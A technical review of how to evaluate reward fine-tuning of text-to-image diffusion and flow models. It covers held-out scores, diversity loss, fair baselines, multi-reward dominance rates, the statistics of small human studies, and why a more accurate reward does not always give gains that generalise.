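A developer can find the source of a failure by generating images from both the training prompts and new prompts, then scoring them with the trained reward and a held-out measure. If the held-out measure rises on the training prompts but not on the new ones, a wider range of training prompts may help. If the trained reward rises on both sets but the held-out measure rises on neither, the more likely cause is the reward itself or how hard the run optimised it.

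### A worked example: Adjoint Matching

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues evaluated their method, Adjoint Matching, on both new prompts and new measures. They tuned a flow model on ImageReward with 40,000 prompts, generated images for 1,000 test prompts, and repeated the whole procedure three times with different random sets of prompts. The table gives some results for sampling without added noise, with standard errors. Diversity is the average distance between images of the same prompt, as measured by DreamSim, an image-similarity network. The weight λ multiplies the ImageReward score during tuning.

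| Generator | PickScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.15 ± 0.07 | 17.89 ± 0.16 | 56.53 ± 1.52 |
| DRaFT-1 | 19.37 ± 0.06 | 24.37 ± 0.17 | 27.39 ± 1.14 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 19.57 ± 0.09 | 23.29 ± 0.18 | 43.10 ± 1.76 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 19.76 ± 0.08 | 24.49 ± 0.27 | 37.24 ± 1.57 |

The gains on HPSv2 and PickScore are many times larger than their standard errors, so tuning on ImageReward clearly raised two scores it did not optimise. This is better evidence that gains carry over than a rise in HPSv2 after training on PickScore would be, because ImageReward is built on BLIP, while HPSv2 and PickScore are both built on CLIP. However, the two scores together provide little more evidence than one independent measure would.

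The gains came with a loss of diversity. At λ = 12,500, Adjoint Matching lost 34% of the base model's diversity, and DRaFT-1 lost 52%. HPSv2 alone would not reveal this difference, because the two methods' scores differ by only 0.12, which is less than the gap's standard error of about 0.32.

The last part of the gain also came with the largest loss of diversity per point gained. At λ = 1,000, Adjoint Matching had already achieved 82% of its final gain on HPSv2 and 88% on PickScore, with 70% of its final loss of diversity. Raising λ to 12,500 added 1.20 points of HPSv2 and reduced diversity by another 5.86 points. A user who wants several different pictures to choose from might prefer the lower setting.

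HPSv2 and PickScore only predict what people would choose, so these results do not show that people prefer the tuned images. They also do not show that the quality of ImageReward caused the gains to carry over, because every method in the comparison used the same reward. Testing the effect of reward quality would require changing the reward while holding the method fixed. The tuning method alone made a large difference. An older way of solving the same optimisation problem, with the same reward and the same λ of 12,500, raised HPSv2 only to 19.73 in roughly the same training time and kept diversity at 53.36.

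The base model and the tuned generator also have to be compared using the same sampler. Adding noise during sampling lowered the base model's HPSv2 score from 17.89 to 16.19 and its PickScore from 18.15 to 17.25. Comparing these lower scores with those of a tuned generator sampled without noise would therefore have inflated the PickScore gain by more than half.

### A fair baseline

Shin and colleagues' 2026 results show the same thing for another sampling setting. Their method, Efficient Adjoint Matching, aims at the same tilted distribution as the original Adjoint Matching, but took 16 GPU-hours instead of 64 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The original needs 40 noisy steps for each training image, plus a backward calculation through the base model. The new method can produce training images in 10 steps without noise, and it replaces the backward calculation with a short formula by measuring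 the generator's changes from a simpler reference process.

The table shows the results of tuning on PickScore. Guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence, doubles the computation needed to generate an image.

| Generator | PickScore (trained on) | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | CLIP score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.34 | 0.214 | −0.58 | 0.226 | 5.29 |
| Base model with guidance | 21.82 | 0.265 | 0.65 | 0.275 | 5.41 |
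| Adjoint Matching | 23.00 | 0.292 | 0.97 | 0.259 | 6.25 |
| Efficient Adjoint Matching | 23.16 | 0.297 | 0.95 | 0.252 | 6.27 |
| Efficient Adjoint Matching with guidance | 23.25 | 0.309 | 1.19 | 0.273 | 5.99 |

Without guidance, the new method raised ImageReward by 1.53 points. Guidance alone, with no tuning, raised the base model's score by 1.23 points, or 80% as much, and gave 61% of the method's gain on HPSv2.1. Most people who use this generator turn guidance on, so the two guided rows make the fairest comparison. There, the method raises ImageReward from 0.65 to 1.19 and HPSv2.1 from 0.265 to 0.309. The gain still carries over to both a BLIP-based and a CLIP-based measure, but it is much smaller than the unguided comparison suggests. The CLIP score is almost unchanged, at 0.273 against 0.275, so the improvement probably has more to do with appearance than with fit to the prompt.

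The carry-over is harder to see on another generator, SANA 1.0. The tuned generator without guidance scored 23.30 on PickScore and 1.04 on ImageReward, while the base model with guidance scored 22.55 and 1.05. Guidance gives the base model an advantage here, but the comparison is still useful for someone deciding whether to tune, because guidance is the obvious alternative.

Shin and colleagues also warn against relying on scores alone. They tried two other ways to estimate one term in their training target. Both raised the average PickScore above the unguided base model's 20.34, to 21.78 and 21.54, but the generators often produced visibly corrupted images.

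### Plotting one score against another

A table of final scores cannot show whether one method preserved more quality than another or only optimised less. Zhang and colleagues therefore plot the trained reward on the horizontal axis and a held-out score on the vertical axis, with a point for each stage of training. They call this measure cross-reward generalisation. A method with a higher curve has a better held-out score at the same trained reward. A curve that flattens or turns down indicates over-optimisation.

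Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' table can't be used to compare methods at equal reward, because it compares them after roughly equal training time and omits ImageReward, the reward used in training. We therefore can't tell from the final scores whether DRaFT-1 lost more variety because it raised ImageReward further.

Zhang and colleagues tested three pairs of training reward and evaluation measure: the aesthetic score with ImageReward, HPSv2 with PickScore, and PickScore with HPSv2. TDPO did better than DDPO and AlignProp on all three. The first pair is the strongest evidence, because both models in each of the other pairs belong to the CLIP family.

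The slopes of such curves are not comparable between pairs, because every score has its own scale. A developer can put them on a common scale by dividing each gain by the score's typical spread among the base model's images of one prompt:

carry-over ratio = (held-out gain / held-out spread) / (trained gain / trained spread)

If the trained reward has risen by two spreads and the held-out score by half a spread, the ratio is 0.25. The ratio is worth calculating between successive checkpoints as well as over the whole run, because a large early gain can keep the whole-run ratio positive even when the ratio between checkpoints turns negative late in training.

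What counts as a good ratio depends on what the reward is for. There is no reason to expect training on lettering to make pictures more beautiful, so a flat HPSv3 curve would be a success there, but it would be a disappointment after training on a general preference reward.

### When an average hides the trade

Some papers average several measures, which can hide how much of the gain comes from the trained reward. Han and colleagues ranked methods by their average percentage change on four scores, but one was text accuracy, which defined the preferences used in training. The table separates text accuracy from the three held-out scores: GenEval, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward. All figures are for guidance scale 4.5.

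| Method | Text accuracy (trained on) | Average of all four | Average of the three held-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on preferred images only | +25.4% | +13.1% | +9.0% |
| FlowDPO | +18.6% | −8.6% | −17.6% |
| FlowDPO with a KL penalty | +55.9% | +13.8% | −0.3% |
| ThermoDPO | +47.5% | +16.0% | +5.5% |

ThermoDPO has the highest average across all four scores, but ordinary training on preferred images does best on the held-out scores. FlowDPO with a KL penalty comes second on the four-score average but gains almost nothing on the held-out scores. Percentages are also a poor way to measure gains on scores with no natural zero. For example, adding ten points to every HPSv3 score would reduce ThermoDPO's HPSv3 gain from 9.0% to 4.2%.

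Even an average over held-out scores can rise while some images get worse, if others gain a lot on one score. Ba and colleagues therefore compare each image from the tuned model with the base model's image for the same prompt. Their Joint Domination Rate is the share of tuned images that score no lower on any reward and higher on at least one. Their Joint Collapse Rate is the share that score no higher on any reward and lower on at least one. Images that improve on some rewards and worsen on others count towards neither rate.

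A high rate is hard to interpret without a reference value. If tuning had no effect and the four rewards were independent, each comparison would have a 50% chance of a win, so the chance of winning all four would be 1/16, or 6.25%, and the collapse rate would be the same. Correlated rewards raise both rates, because an image that wins on one reward is more likely to win on the others. If the score differences are normally distributed and each pair of rewards has a correlation of 0.5, both rates rise to 20% even when tuning has no effect. With perfect correlation, both would be 50%.

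The two rates should therefore always appear together. When Ba and colleagues tuned on the ICT reward alone, more images got worse on every measure (a collapse rate of 10.2%) than got better on every measure (a domination rate of 7.7%). The domination rate alone would have looked slightly better than chance. Multiplying the four separate win rates gives an expected domination rate of 4.8%, and the same calculation for losses gives 7.4%. Both observed rates are higher because the rewards are correlated. The team's full method did better, with 17.1% domination and 2.4% collapse.

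A developer can measure the reference value by generating two sets of images with the base model from different starting noise and calculating both rates between them. The rates should also cover only rewards held out of training. Ba and colleagues used all four of their rewards to train their full method, at least until the system dropped two of them, so the 17.1% shows how well the method balanced the rewards it was trained on more than how far its gains carried over to others.

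The team presents a fall in the collapse rate from 2.57% to 2.39% as a sign that the method suppresses reward hacking. The test prompts came from Parti-Prompts, a public set of about 1,600 prompts. With one image per prompt, each rate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so the 0.2-point fall could easily be chance.

The larger claim, an 11-point gain in joint domination on the two strong rewards, also needs checking. The nearest competitor, tuned on the HP reward alone, is listed as beating the base model on both rewards for 36.2% of images. Yet 52.5% of its images beat the base model on ICT and 90.3% beat it on HP. Those shares add up to 142.8%, so at least 42.8% of images must have won on both. Unless ties were counted differently in the two calculations, one of the figures is wrong, and the full method's lead is at most about five points.

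### Asking people

All these scores predict human choices, so the final check is to have people compare the images. The raters should not know which generator made which image, and the order should be random so that a habit of choosing the left-hand picture cancels out. The developer should fix the prompts and settings in advance and show the first images each generator produces, since hand-picked examples can make almost any generator look good. The comparison should also include the base model, because otherwise it can show which tuned generator is best but not whether tuning helped.

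Evaluations should ask raters about prompt fit and image quality separately, because tuning often improves one at the expense of the other. When Han and colleagues did this, ThermoDPO was competitive with the other methods on text accuracy and generally did better on visual quality, a difference that a single question would have obscured. They also reported ties. This matters because "60% preferred, 40% not" is a different result from "20% preferred, 80% tied". To judge variety, raters have to see several images from each generator for the same prompt.

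Many human evaluations of these gains use about 30 prompts. For example, in *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with a new reinforcement-learning method and compared it with two existing methods, GRPO-Guard and DiffusionNFT. Eight evaluators, who did not know which method had made each image, judged images from a pool of 30 prompts on quality, fit to the prompt and appeal. The new method received 51.4% of the preferences, GRPO-Guard 29.4% and DiffusionNFT 19.2%. The team takes this as a sign that the rise in reward was not only the result of over-optimising the PickScore reward.

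The study gives no confidence interval, but it is easy to estimate one. For a share p based on n independent judgements, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. If each of the 30 prompts counts as one judgement, the standard error for 51.4% is √(0.514 × 0.486 / 30), or 9.1 points, and the interval runs from 34% to 69%. With three methods, chance alone would give 33%.

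Eight evaluators provide more information than one, but less than eight times as much, because most of them will favour the same method when a prompt suits it. If m evaluators judge each prompt and their judgements correlate at ρ, the effective number of judgements is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table assumes that every evaluator made one choice for every prompt, giving 240 choices in total.

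| Correlation between evaluators | Effective judgements | Interval for the 51.4% share | Interval for the lead over GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (complete agreement) | 30 | 34% to 69% | −9 to 53 points |
| 0.3 | 77 | 40% to 63% | 3 to 41 points |
| 0 (no agreement beyond chance) | 240 | 45% to 58% | 11 to 33 points |

The new method is probably better than GRPO-Guard, but the study can't show by how much. It also provides little evidence about over-optimisation because it leaves out the base model that all three generators started from, and all three could be worse than that model.

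By contrast, the automatic score varied little between training runs. Over three runs, the new method's final PickScore was 23.56 (standard deviation 0.015), against 23.22 (0.013) for DiffusionNFT. This shows that the new method reliably raises PickScore, but it doesn't make the human result any more certain.

With only two generators, 30 prompts can still detect a very large difference. With one vote per prompt, a generator has to win at least 21 of 30 to pass a significance test at the 5% level. If people prefer it 60% of the time, it will reach 21 wins in only about 18% of such studies. An 80% chance of detecting the preference takes about 50 prompts if the true rate is 70%, about 190 if it is 60%, and about 780 if it is 55%.

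Adding prompts usually helps more than adding raters per prompt. If ratings of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, then rating 30 prompts gives the equivalent of at most 100 independent judgements, however many people rate each one. Rating 240 prompts once each gives 240. The developer should still divide the prompts among many raters so that no single person's taste decides the result.

Readers also need to know how many judgements each percentage rests on. Ba and colleagues describe a study with ten annotators and 300 prompts, in which their method won between 61.29% and 79.57% of comparisons with seven alternatives. All seven win rates match multiples of 1/93 after rounding, so each comparison probably rests on 93 judgements. If so, the narrowest win, 61.29% against the generator tuned on HP alone, has an interval from about 51% to 71%. The 76.34% win over the base model is secure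 even with so few judgements, because its interval runs from about 68% to 85%.

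## Does a better reward give gains that generalise?

When a tuned generator's gains hold up on other measures, the reward may be the reason, but so may the tuning method, an early stopping point or an easy test. Isolating the reward's effect requires changing the reward while keeping the generator, the training prompts and the tuning method the same. Several teams have published comparisons of this kind, and their results don't all agree.

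### Different rewards on the same generator

Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro-1B separately on HPS, the object detector and ORM, and also on HPS and the detector together. They tracked eight scores during each run, and the scores that rose mostly resembled the training reward. Training on HPS raised the scores for appearance and lowered those for object placement and prompt match, while training on the detector or ORM did the opposite. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run. Training on HPS and the detector together gave steadier and more moderate gains.

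Judging by these curves alone, the gains hardly seem to carry over. The team also scored the tuned generators on WISE, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the table gives the overall scores.

| Training reward | Janus-Pro-1B | Janus-Pro-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.278 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.451 |
| Object detector | 0.329 | 0.469 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.485 |
| HPS and detector | 0.379 | 0.516 |
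| T2I-R1 | 0.392 | 0.516 |

Every reward improved the smaller model on all three parts of WISE. Even training on the detector raised the WISE aesthetics score from 0.38 to 0.44, although the aesthetic score measured during that run fell. The two results come from different judges and different prompts, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that a claim about whether gains generalise can depend heavily on the evaluator.

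The larger model's results are less encouraging. Training on HPS raised its aesthetics from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and consistency from 0.43 to 0.42. The overall score fell because WISE weights consistency heavily; with equal weights, the average would have risen slightly, from 0.511 to 0.515. The loss of realism is more concerning, because the same reward had raised realism in the smaller model.

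A likely explanation is that the 1B model started with so many faults that training it to make attractive pictures removed some of them. The 7B model had fewer faults, so more of its increase in HPS had to come from vivid colour. If this is right, HPS was a good enough reward for the 1B model but not for the 7B model, and measuring its accuracy on a fixed test set could not have revealed the difference.

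On the 7B model, the two rewards together also raised the score by 0.048, while HPS alone lowered it and the detector alone left it unchanged. Neither reward measures artefacts well, so the gain more likely came from each limiting over-optimisation of the other. T2I-R1's four rewards did no better than these two on this model.

### Testing the claim that accurate rewards are safer

In their multi-reward study, Ba and colleagues argue that the strong rewards, ICT and HP, give more reliable guidance than the weak ones, CLIP and HPS. But in their run on CLIP alone, ICT rose with CLIP while HPS and HP fell, so the rewards split by what they measure rather than by strength. CLIP and ICT score how well the image matches the text, while HPS and HP are preference scores that respond more to appearance. The Janus-Pro curves show the same split.

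The single-reward runs are a more direct test because they share all their training settings. The table below compares each run's images with the base model's images for the same prompts. Its result columns give, in order, the share of images that scored higher on the trained reward, the average of that share over the other three rewards, the share that scored higher on all four, and the share that scored lower on all four.

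| Training reward | Accuracy | Better on trained reward | Better on the other three (average) | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.3% | 52.6% | 47.6% | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| HPS | 72.9% | 88.3% | 43.0% | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| ICT | 87.6% | 57.0% | 44.2% | 7.7% | 10.2% |
| HP | 88.5% | 90.3% | 51.3% | 13.7% | 4.1% |

HP fits the claim, since the generator tuned on it had the most images that improved on every reward. ICT is nearly as accurate as HP, but the generator tuned on it had the fewest images that improved on every reward and the most that got worse on every reward, which contradicts the claim. With about 1,600 test prompts, the differences between 7.7%, 8.0% and 8.1% could easily be chance, but the gap between ICT and HP is far too large to be.

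The team also reports the share of images that improve on both strong rewards, ICT and HP. The generator tuned on ICT reached only 20.6%, compared with 20.8% for the one tuned on HPS and 23.8% for the one tuned on CLIP, even though this measure should favour training on ICT or HP because the trained reward is then half of the test.

The joint rates also depend on how far each run raised its own reward. An image that improved on the trained reward can't count as worse on all four. The HPS run improved HPS on 88% of images, so its collapse rate could not exceed about 12%, whereas ICT's could have reached 43%. HP also has an advantage in joint improvement because it won more often on its own score than ICT did. If the rewards were independent, that alone would make joint improvement 1.6 times as common under HP as under ICT, and the observed ratio is 1.8. Much of the difference between the two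 strong rewards may therefore come from how far each run raised its own reward.

The comparison is fairer when each generator is scored without the reward it was trained on, and more accurate rewards then show little sign of an advantage. Only the generator tuned on HP beat the base model more than half the time on the other three rewards, and its win rate was barely above half. CLIP, the least accurate reward, came second. HPS came last, although its low collapse rate had made it look better.

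None of the four runs trained on the aesthetic score, PickScore or ImageReward, so these scores are another check on whether the gains generalise. Training on HP raised all three slightly. PickScore, for example, rose from 22.74 to 22.77. Training on ICT left the aesthetic score almost unchanged and slightly lowered the other two. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic score and ImageReward the most, but also lowered PickScore the most.

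ICT may have produced poor results, even if its judgements were accurate, because the generator had little room to improve on it. Ba and colleagues designed ICT to measure how fully an image contains what the text asks for, and HP to guide further improvement using image features alone once ICT reaches its ceiling. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo already averaged 0.897 on ICT, and training raised that only to 0.899. A reward can accurately predict choices between good and bad pictures but do little to improve a generator that seldom makes bad ones. ICT's test accuracy may also overstate its quality, since it partly reflects recognition of the detailed pictures in the group's own dataset.

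In the runs that combined all four rewards, giving more weight to the two strong ones, ICT and HP, had no clear benefit. When these two received 80% of the total weight, 12.4% of images improved on every measure and 3.7% got worse on every measure. With equal weights, the figures were 12.7% and 3.2%. The rewards have different scales, so the weights are only a rough guide to each reward's influence.

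Accuracy also did not predict which reward would break down first. In the joint run described earlier, HPS broke down long before CLIP. The strong rewards, HP and ICT, can break down too. The team's collapsed images for HP had edge artefacts and over-saturated colour transitions, while those for ICT were overly smooth and flat. ICT's collapse was the mildest of the four, which partly supports the claim, but its run had also raised its own reward very little.

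### Equal accuracy with different coverage

Su and colleagues come closest to holding preference accuracy constant. They trained two versions of a reward model from the vision-language model Qwen3-2B, one on ImageReward's comparisons alone and the other also on about 37,000 caption pairs. Each pair has a right and a wrong caption for the same image, and the wrong one might give a number that is off by one or replace "left" with "right". Both versions matched 66.3% of human choices in ImageReward's test set, but on the eight tests of visual understanding, the first averaged 78.4% and the second 85.3%.

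The team tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with each version of the reward, using the same reinforcement-learning method, and tested the resulting generators on 900 prompts from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that covers colours, positions and numbers. The generator tuned on the narrower reward did worse on all three kinds of prompt, even though the two rewards looked identical on a preference test.

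The extra training pairs teach exactly the skills that this benchmark measures, so the result is stronger evidence about prompt-following than about preference in general. The difference can also be seen as one of accuracy on another test. On pairs of generated images that people compared for fit to the prompt, the version with caption pairs was 5.6 points more accurate overall and 8.9 points more accurate on counting. A single accuracy figure averages over the kinds of error that appear in one test set, and the kinds that matter for tuning may be rare there.

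HPSv3 is an example of poor coverage. It matched slightly more of ImageReward's human choices than either version did, but when Su and colleagues tuned on it, the generator tended to draw photorealistic, conventionally attractive faces whatever the prompt said. When one prompt asked for a two-dimensional vector logo on a white background, the generator produced a photographic portrait on a black one. Someone judging by attractiveness alone might well prefer the portrait to the logo.

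In Ban and colleagues' experiments, broadening the reward raised the win rate more than using a better preference reward did. Replacing PickScore with the Arena reward, which learned from about nine times as many examples, raised the win rate by less than 5 points. Adding the requested-content checklist to PickScore, which largely misses what the checklist covers, raised it by nearly 12. When either preference reward was used alone, its score kept rising while actual quality levelled off and then fell.

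Better data still helped once the checklists were in place. The Arena reward kept a lead of about 6 points over PickScore, and its win rate rose with the number of votes. Accuracy and coverage seem to work together, with more votes improving the judgement of appearance and the checklists preventing the generator from neglecting everything but appearance.

The way a score is obtained from a model can matter too. *Read It Back* (2026) compares three ways of using a pretrained multimodal language model as a reward. The first asks the model to rate the match between image and text from 1 to 5, and the second is VQAScore's method. The third uses the probability the model assigns to the original prompt given the image. The choice had a large effect on the tuned generator, and the third method gave the best results on every measure in the comparison. All three draw on the same knowledge of images,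 but a five-point scale, for instance, gives many images the same score.

### Accuracy on images from a newer generator

The strongest human evidence for a better reward comes from *HPSv3++*. The team tuned Qwen-Image with Flow-GRPO on either HPSv3 or its successor, HPSv3++, with all other settings the same. Twelve annotators compared the resulting images for 100 prompts and preferred those from the HPSv3++ run 77.5% of the time. Even if each prompt counts as one judgement, the 95% interval is about 69% to 86%. The comparison left out the base model, so it doesn't show how much either reward improved the generator.

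HPSv3++ is more accurate than HPSv3 on images from newer generators, such as those in GenAI-Bench, where it is right 76.3% of the time against 70.8%. It is slightly less accurate on the older test sets, at 66.0% against 66.8% on ImageReward's pairs and 70.5% against 72.2% on Pick-a-Pic. Someone who used the older sets to choose between the two would have picked HPSv3, the worse reward for Qwen-Image.

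The table compares the two Qwen-Image runs at successive checkpoints on four measures that neither run used in training.

| Measure | Base model | HPSv3, step 300 | HPSv3++, step 300 | HPSv3, step 500 | HPSv3++, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.288 | 0.304 | 0.335 | 0.305 | 0.315 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.885 | 5.879 | 6.175 | 5.991 | 6.065 |
| CLIP score | 0.281 | 0.279 | 0.281 | 0.276 | 0.261 |
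| GenEval | 0.947 | 0.964 | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.968 |

At step 300, the run trained with HPSv3++ led on all four measures. By step 500, it had lost more than a third of its gain on HPSv2, its CLIP score had dropped well below the base model's, and it no longer led on GenEval. The better reward produced a higher peak, but training still needed to stop there to keep the gains. The drop in CLIP score is the least worrying of these losses, because CLIP may give pictures lower scores simply for containing more detail.

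In the longer run on FLUX.1-dev, training on HPSv3 had lowered the GenEval score from 0.870 to 0.825 after 500 steps, while training on HPSv3++ had raised it to 0.903. HPSv3 did better on the other three measures. On SDXL, both rewards lowered GenEval from 0.869, HPSv3 to 0.803 and HPSv3++ to 0.831. SDXL's other starting scores are identical to Qwen-Image's, which looks like a copying error, so changes measured from them are unreliable.

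Several differences between the two rewards could explain these results. HPSv3++ uses a newer vision-language model, and its human labels cover images from Qwen-Image, the generator in the human study. It was also trained further on unlabelled images, including some from SDXL and FLUX.1-dev at successive points in reinforcement learning. This further training widened the gaps between scores for images from the same prompt, which helps only if the reward ranks the images correctly. HPSv3++ also takes the stage of the reinforcement learning run as an input. The experiment therefore supports the combination of these changes, and in particular training a reward on images like those it will judge, but it can't show how much each change contributed.

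The team also reports that both rewards became easier to hack under more aggressive settings. With milder settings, optimising for HPSv3++ still usually gave slightly better scores, but the difference was harder to see in the images. One would expect this if the two rewards rate most ordinary pictures similarly and differ mainly on those that aggressive optimisation produces.

*RewardDance* tested five sizes of reward model, and its results are consistent with this emphasis on unfamiliar images. The 4-billion-parameter model was less accurate than the 2-billion one on pairs from its own training data but more accurate on pairs from other datasets, and tuning Seedream 3.0 with it gave the higher score for prompt match. Across all five sizes, accuracy on the other datasets never fell as Seedream's score rose. But the reward models also got larger at every step, so size could explain both trends.

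A better reward does not always prevent over-optimisation. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows images from reinforcement-learning runs on PickScore and HPSv3 getting visibly worse as both rewards rise. HPSv3 is much better than PickScore at reading positions in a picture, but it still has errors that a generator can exploit. The evidence consists of example images from the makers of a competing reward, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often.

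### The tuning method and the choice of evaluator

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Step Back to Move Forward*, varied both the reward and the tuning method, so the effects of the two can be compared. They tuned FLUX.1-dev with two existing reinforcement-learning methods, DanceGRPO and MixGRPO, and with their own, RA-GRPO. For half of the training images, RA-GRPO interrupts generation at one random denoising step, takes a step forward with strong guidance from the prompt and a step back with weak guidance, and then continues. The generator learns to reach the corrected state directly, so it doesn't need the extra steps after training.

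The table gives the results on five scores. The trained scores are in bold.

| Training reward | Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | CLIP score | ImageReward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base model | 0.305 | 0.230 | 0.388 | 1.127 | 13.68 |
| HPSv2.1 | DanceGRPO | **0.359** | 0.227 | 0.362 | 1.273 | 14.40 |
| HPSv2.1 | MixGRPO | **0.370** | 0.227 | 0.363 | 1.377 | 14.72 |
| HPSv2.1 | RA-GRPO | **0.378** | 0.230 | 0.369 | 1.417 | 15.32 |
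| PickScore | DanceGRPO | 0.323 | **0.239** | 0.376 | 1.162 | 12.63 |
| PickScore | MixGRPO | 0.323 | **0.238** | 0.378 | 1.193 | 12.98 |
| PickScore | RA-GRPO | 0.332 | **0.241** | 0.389 | 1.322 | 14.25 |
| HPSv2.1 and CLIP | DanceGRPO | **0.347** | 0.228 | **0.386** | 1.263 | 14.12 |
| HPSv2.1 and CLIP | MixGRPO | **0.353** | 0.229 | **0.394** | 1.363 | 14.27 |
| HPSv2.1 and CLIP | RA-GRPO | **0.359** | 0.231 | **0.402** | 1.445 | 14.50 |

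The training method affected HPSv3 scores about as much as the reward did. Training on PickScore lowered HPSv3 with DanceGRPO and MixGRPO but raised it with RA-GRPO, so whether gains carried over to HPSv3 depended on the method. With PickScore as the reward, switching from DanceGRPO to RA-GRPO raised HPSv3 by 1.6 points. Switching the reward from PickScore to HPSv2.1 raised it by 1.8 points with DanceGRPO and 1.1 with RA-GRPO.

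RA-GRPO's advantage probably comes from its guided correction, which uses what the base model has learned about matching images to prompts, information the reward lacks. When Wu and colleagues replaced the guided correction with random noise while training on HPSv2.1, the HPSv3 score fell from 15.32 to 14.70 and the ImageReward score from 1.417 to 1.253. Gentler optimisation can't explain the advantage, because RA-GRPO also reached the highest score in each group on the reward used for training. In a blind comparison on 360 samples, people preferred RA-GRPO's images to DanceGRPO's for fit to the prompt (73%), image quality (69%) and aesthetics (68%).

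Comparing the rewards themselves is harder because the evaluators are not neutral. HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 belong to the same series, and the test prompts come from the HPSv2.1 benchmark, so HPSv3 may be biased towards models trained on HPSv2.1. ImageReward is the most independent of the five scores, with a BLIP encoder and its own human labels. It also rose more after training on HPSv2.1 than on PickScore, by 0.15 against 0.04 with DanceGRPO and 0.29 against 0.20 with RA-GRPO.

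Accuracy could explain that result, since HPSv2 matched more of the human choices in ImageReward's test set than PickScore did, but it is hard to separate from similarity here. A reward that agrees with ImageReward's annotators will tend to agree with a score trained on their choices, so tuning on one will tend to raise the other. PickScore may well be more accurate on Pick-a-Pic, which contains a different group's choices. Training on HPSv2.1 did not raise PickScore with any of the three methods.

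Adding CLIP to the training reward reversed the loss on the CLIP score, but it also halved RA-GRPO's gain on HPSv3, from 1.64 points to 0.81. Broader rewards can therefore lead to smaller gains on some scores. If the number of training steps is fixed, training towards one goal leaves less for the others, so a combined reward may raise every score moderately where a single reward raises some a lot.

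### What "sufficiently good" can mean

These comparisons make more sense if a reward's quality is not a fixed property. The covariance formula given earlier for the tilted distribution makes this precise. For each prompt, adding up the rate of change from a reward weight of 0 to λ gives

gain in mean true value = ∫₀^λ Cov_s(proxy reward, true value) ds

where the covariance at each weight s is taken over the images that the generator would produce at that weight. A reward is sufficiently good for a given λ, in the weakest sense, if this total is positive. In a stricter sense, the covariance also has to stay positive all the way to λ, so that no earlier stopping point would have been better. Either way, what counts is accuracy on the images that optimisation will reach, at the strength actually used.

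Ordinary test accuracy measures something else, and a much less accurate reward can be the better one to train on. In the three-image example, suppose a second, cruder reward gives a score of 1 to half of the better images and 0 to everything else, including flawed images. On pairs of base-model images of different kinds, with ties counted as half, it is right 75% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the original proxy.

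| Reward weight λ | Mean true value, original proxy (98.9% accurate) | Mean true value, crude reward (75% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 2 | −0.04 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −1.29 | 0.54 |

The accurate reward gives the better generator at λ = 1, but the crude reward gives the better one at λ = 2 and above. This is because the accurate reward overrates some bad images, which reverses the generator's improvement under stronger optimisation. The crude reward misses good images, but that only slows improvement. A developer who compared the two rewards only at λ = 1 would therefore choose the one that fails at higher λ.

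The same reasoning explains how HPS could help one Janus-Pro model and reduce the realism of another. The two models generate different images before tuning, so the same reward can covary positively with true preference on one model's images and weakly or negatively on the other's. This reasoning also fits the HPSv3++ run on Qwen-Image, where several measures peaked at step 300 and then declined. The formula describes the tilted distribution, which many tuning methods only approximate. If a method produces images the base model would almost never make, the reward must be accurate on those images too.

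A reward can meet this standard for single images and still not be enough for the generator's purpose. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), 30 steps of training raised ImageReward, a held-out score, from 0.84 to 1.12 on GenEval's prompts, while diversity between images of the same prompt fell from 0.302 to 0.179. ImageReward then rose further, to about 1.2, while diversity stayed near half its original level. The paper therefore reports held-out rewards but does not use them to measure reward hacking. Where people also want variety, the true value in the formula has to be that of a set of images, because single-image scores cannot measure variety.
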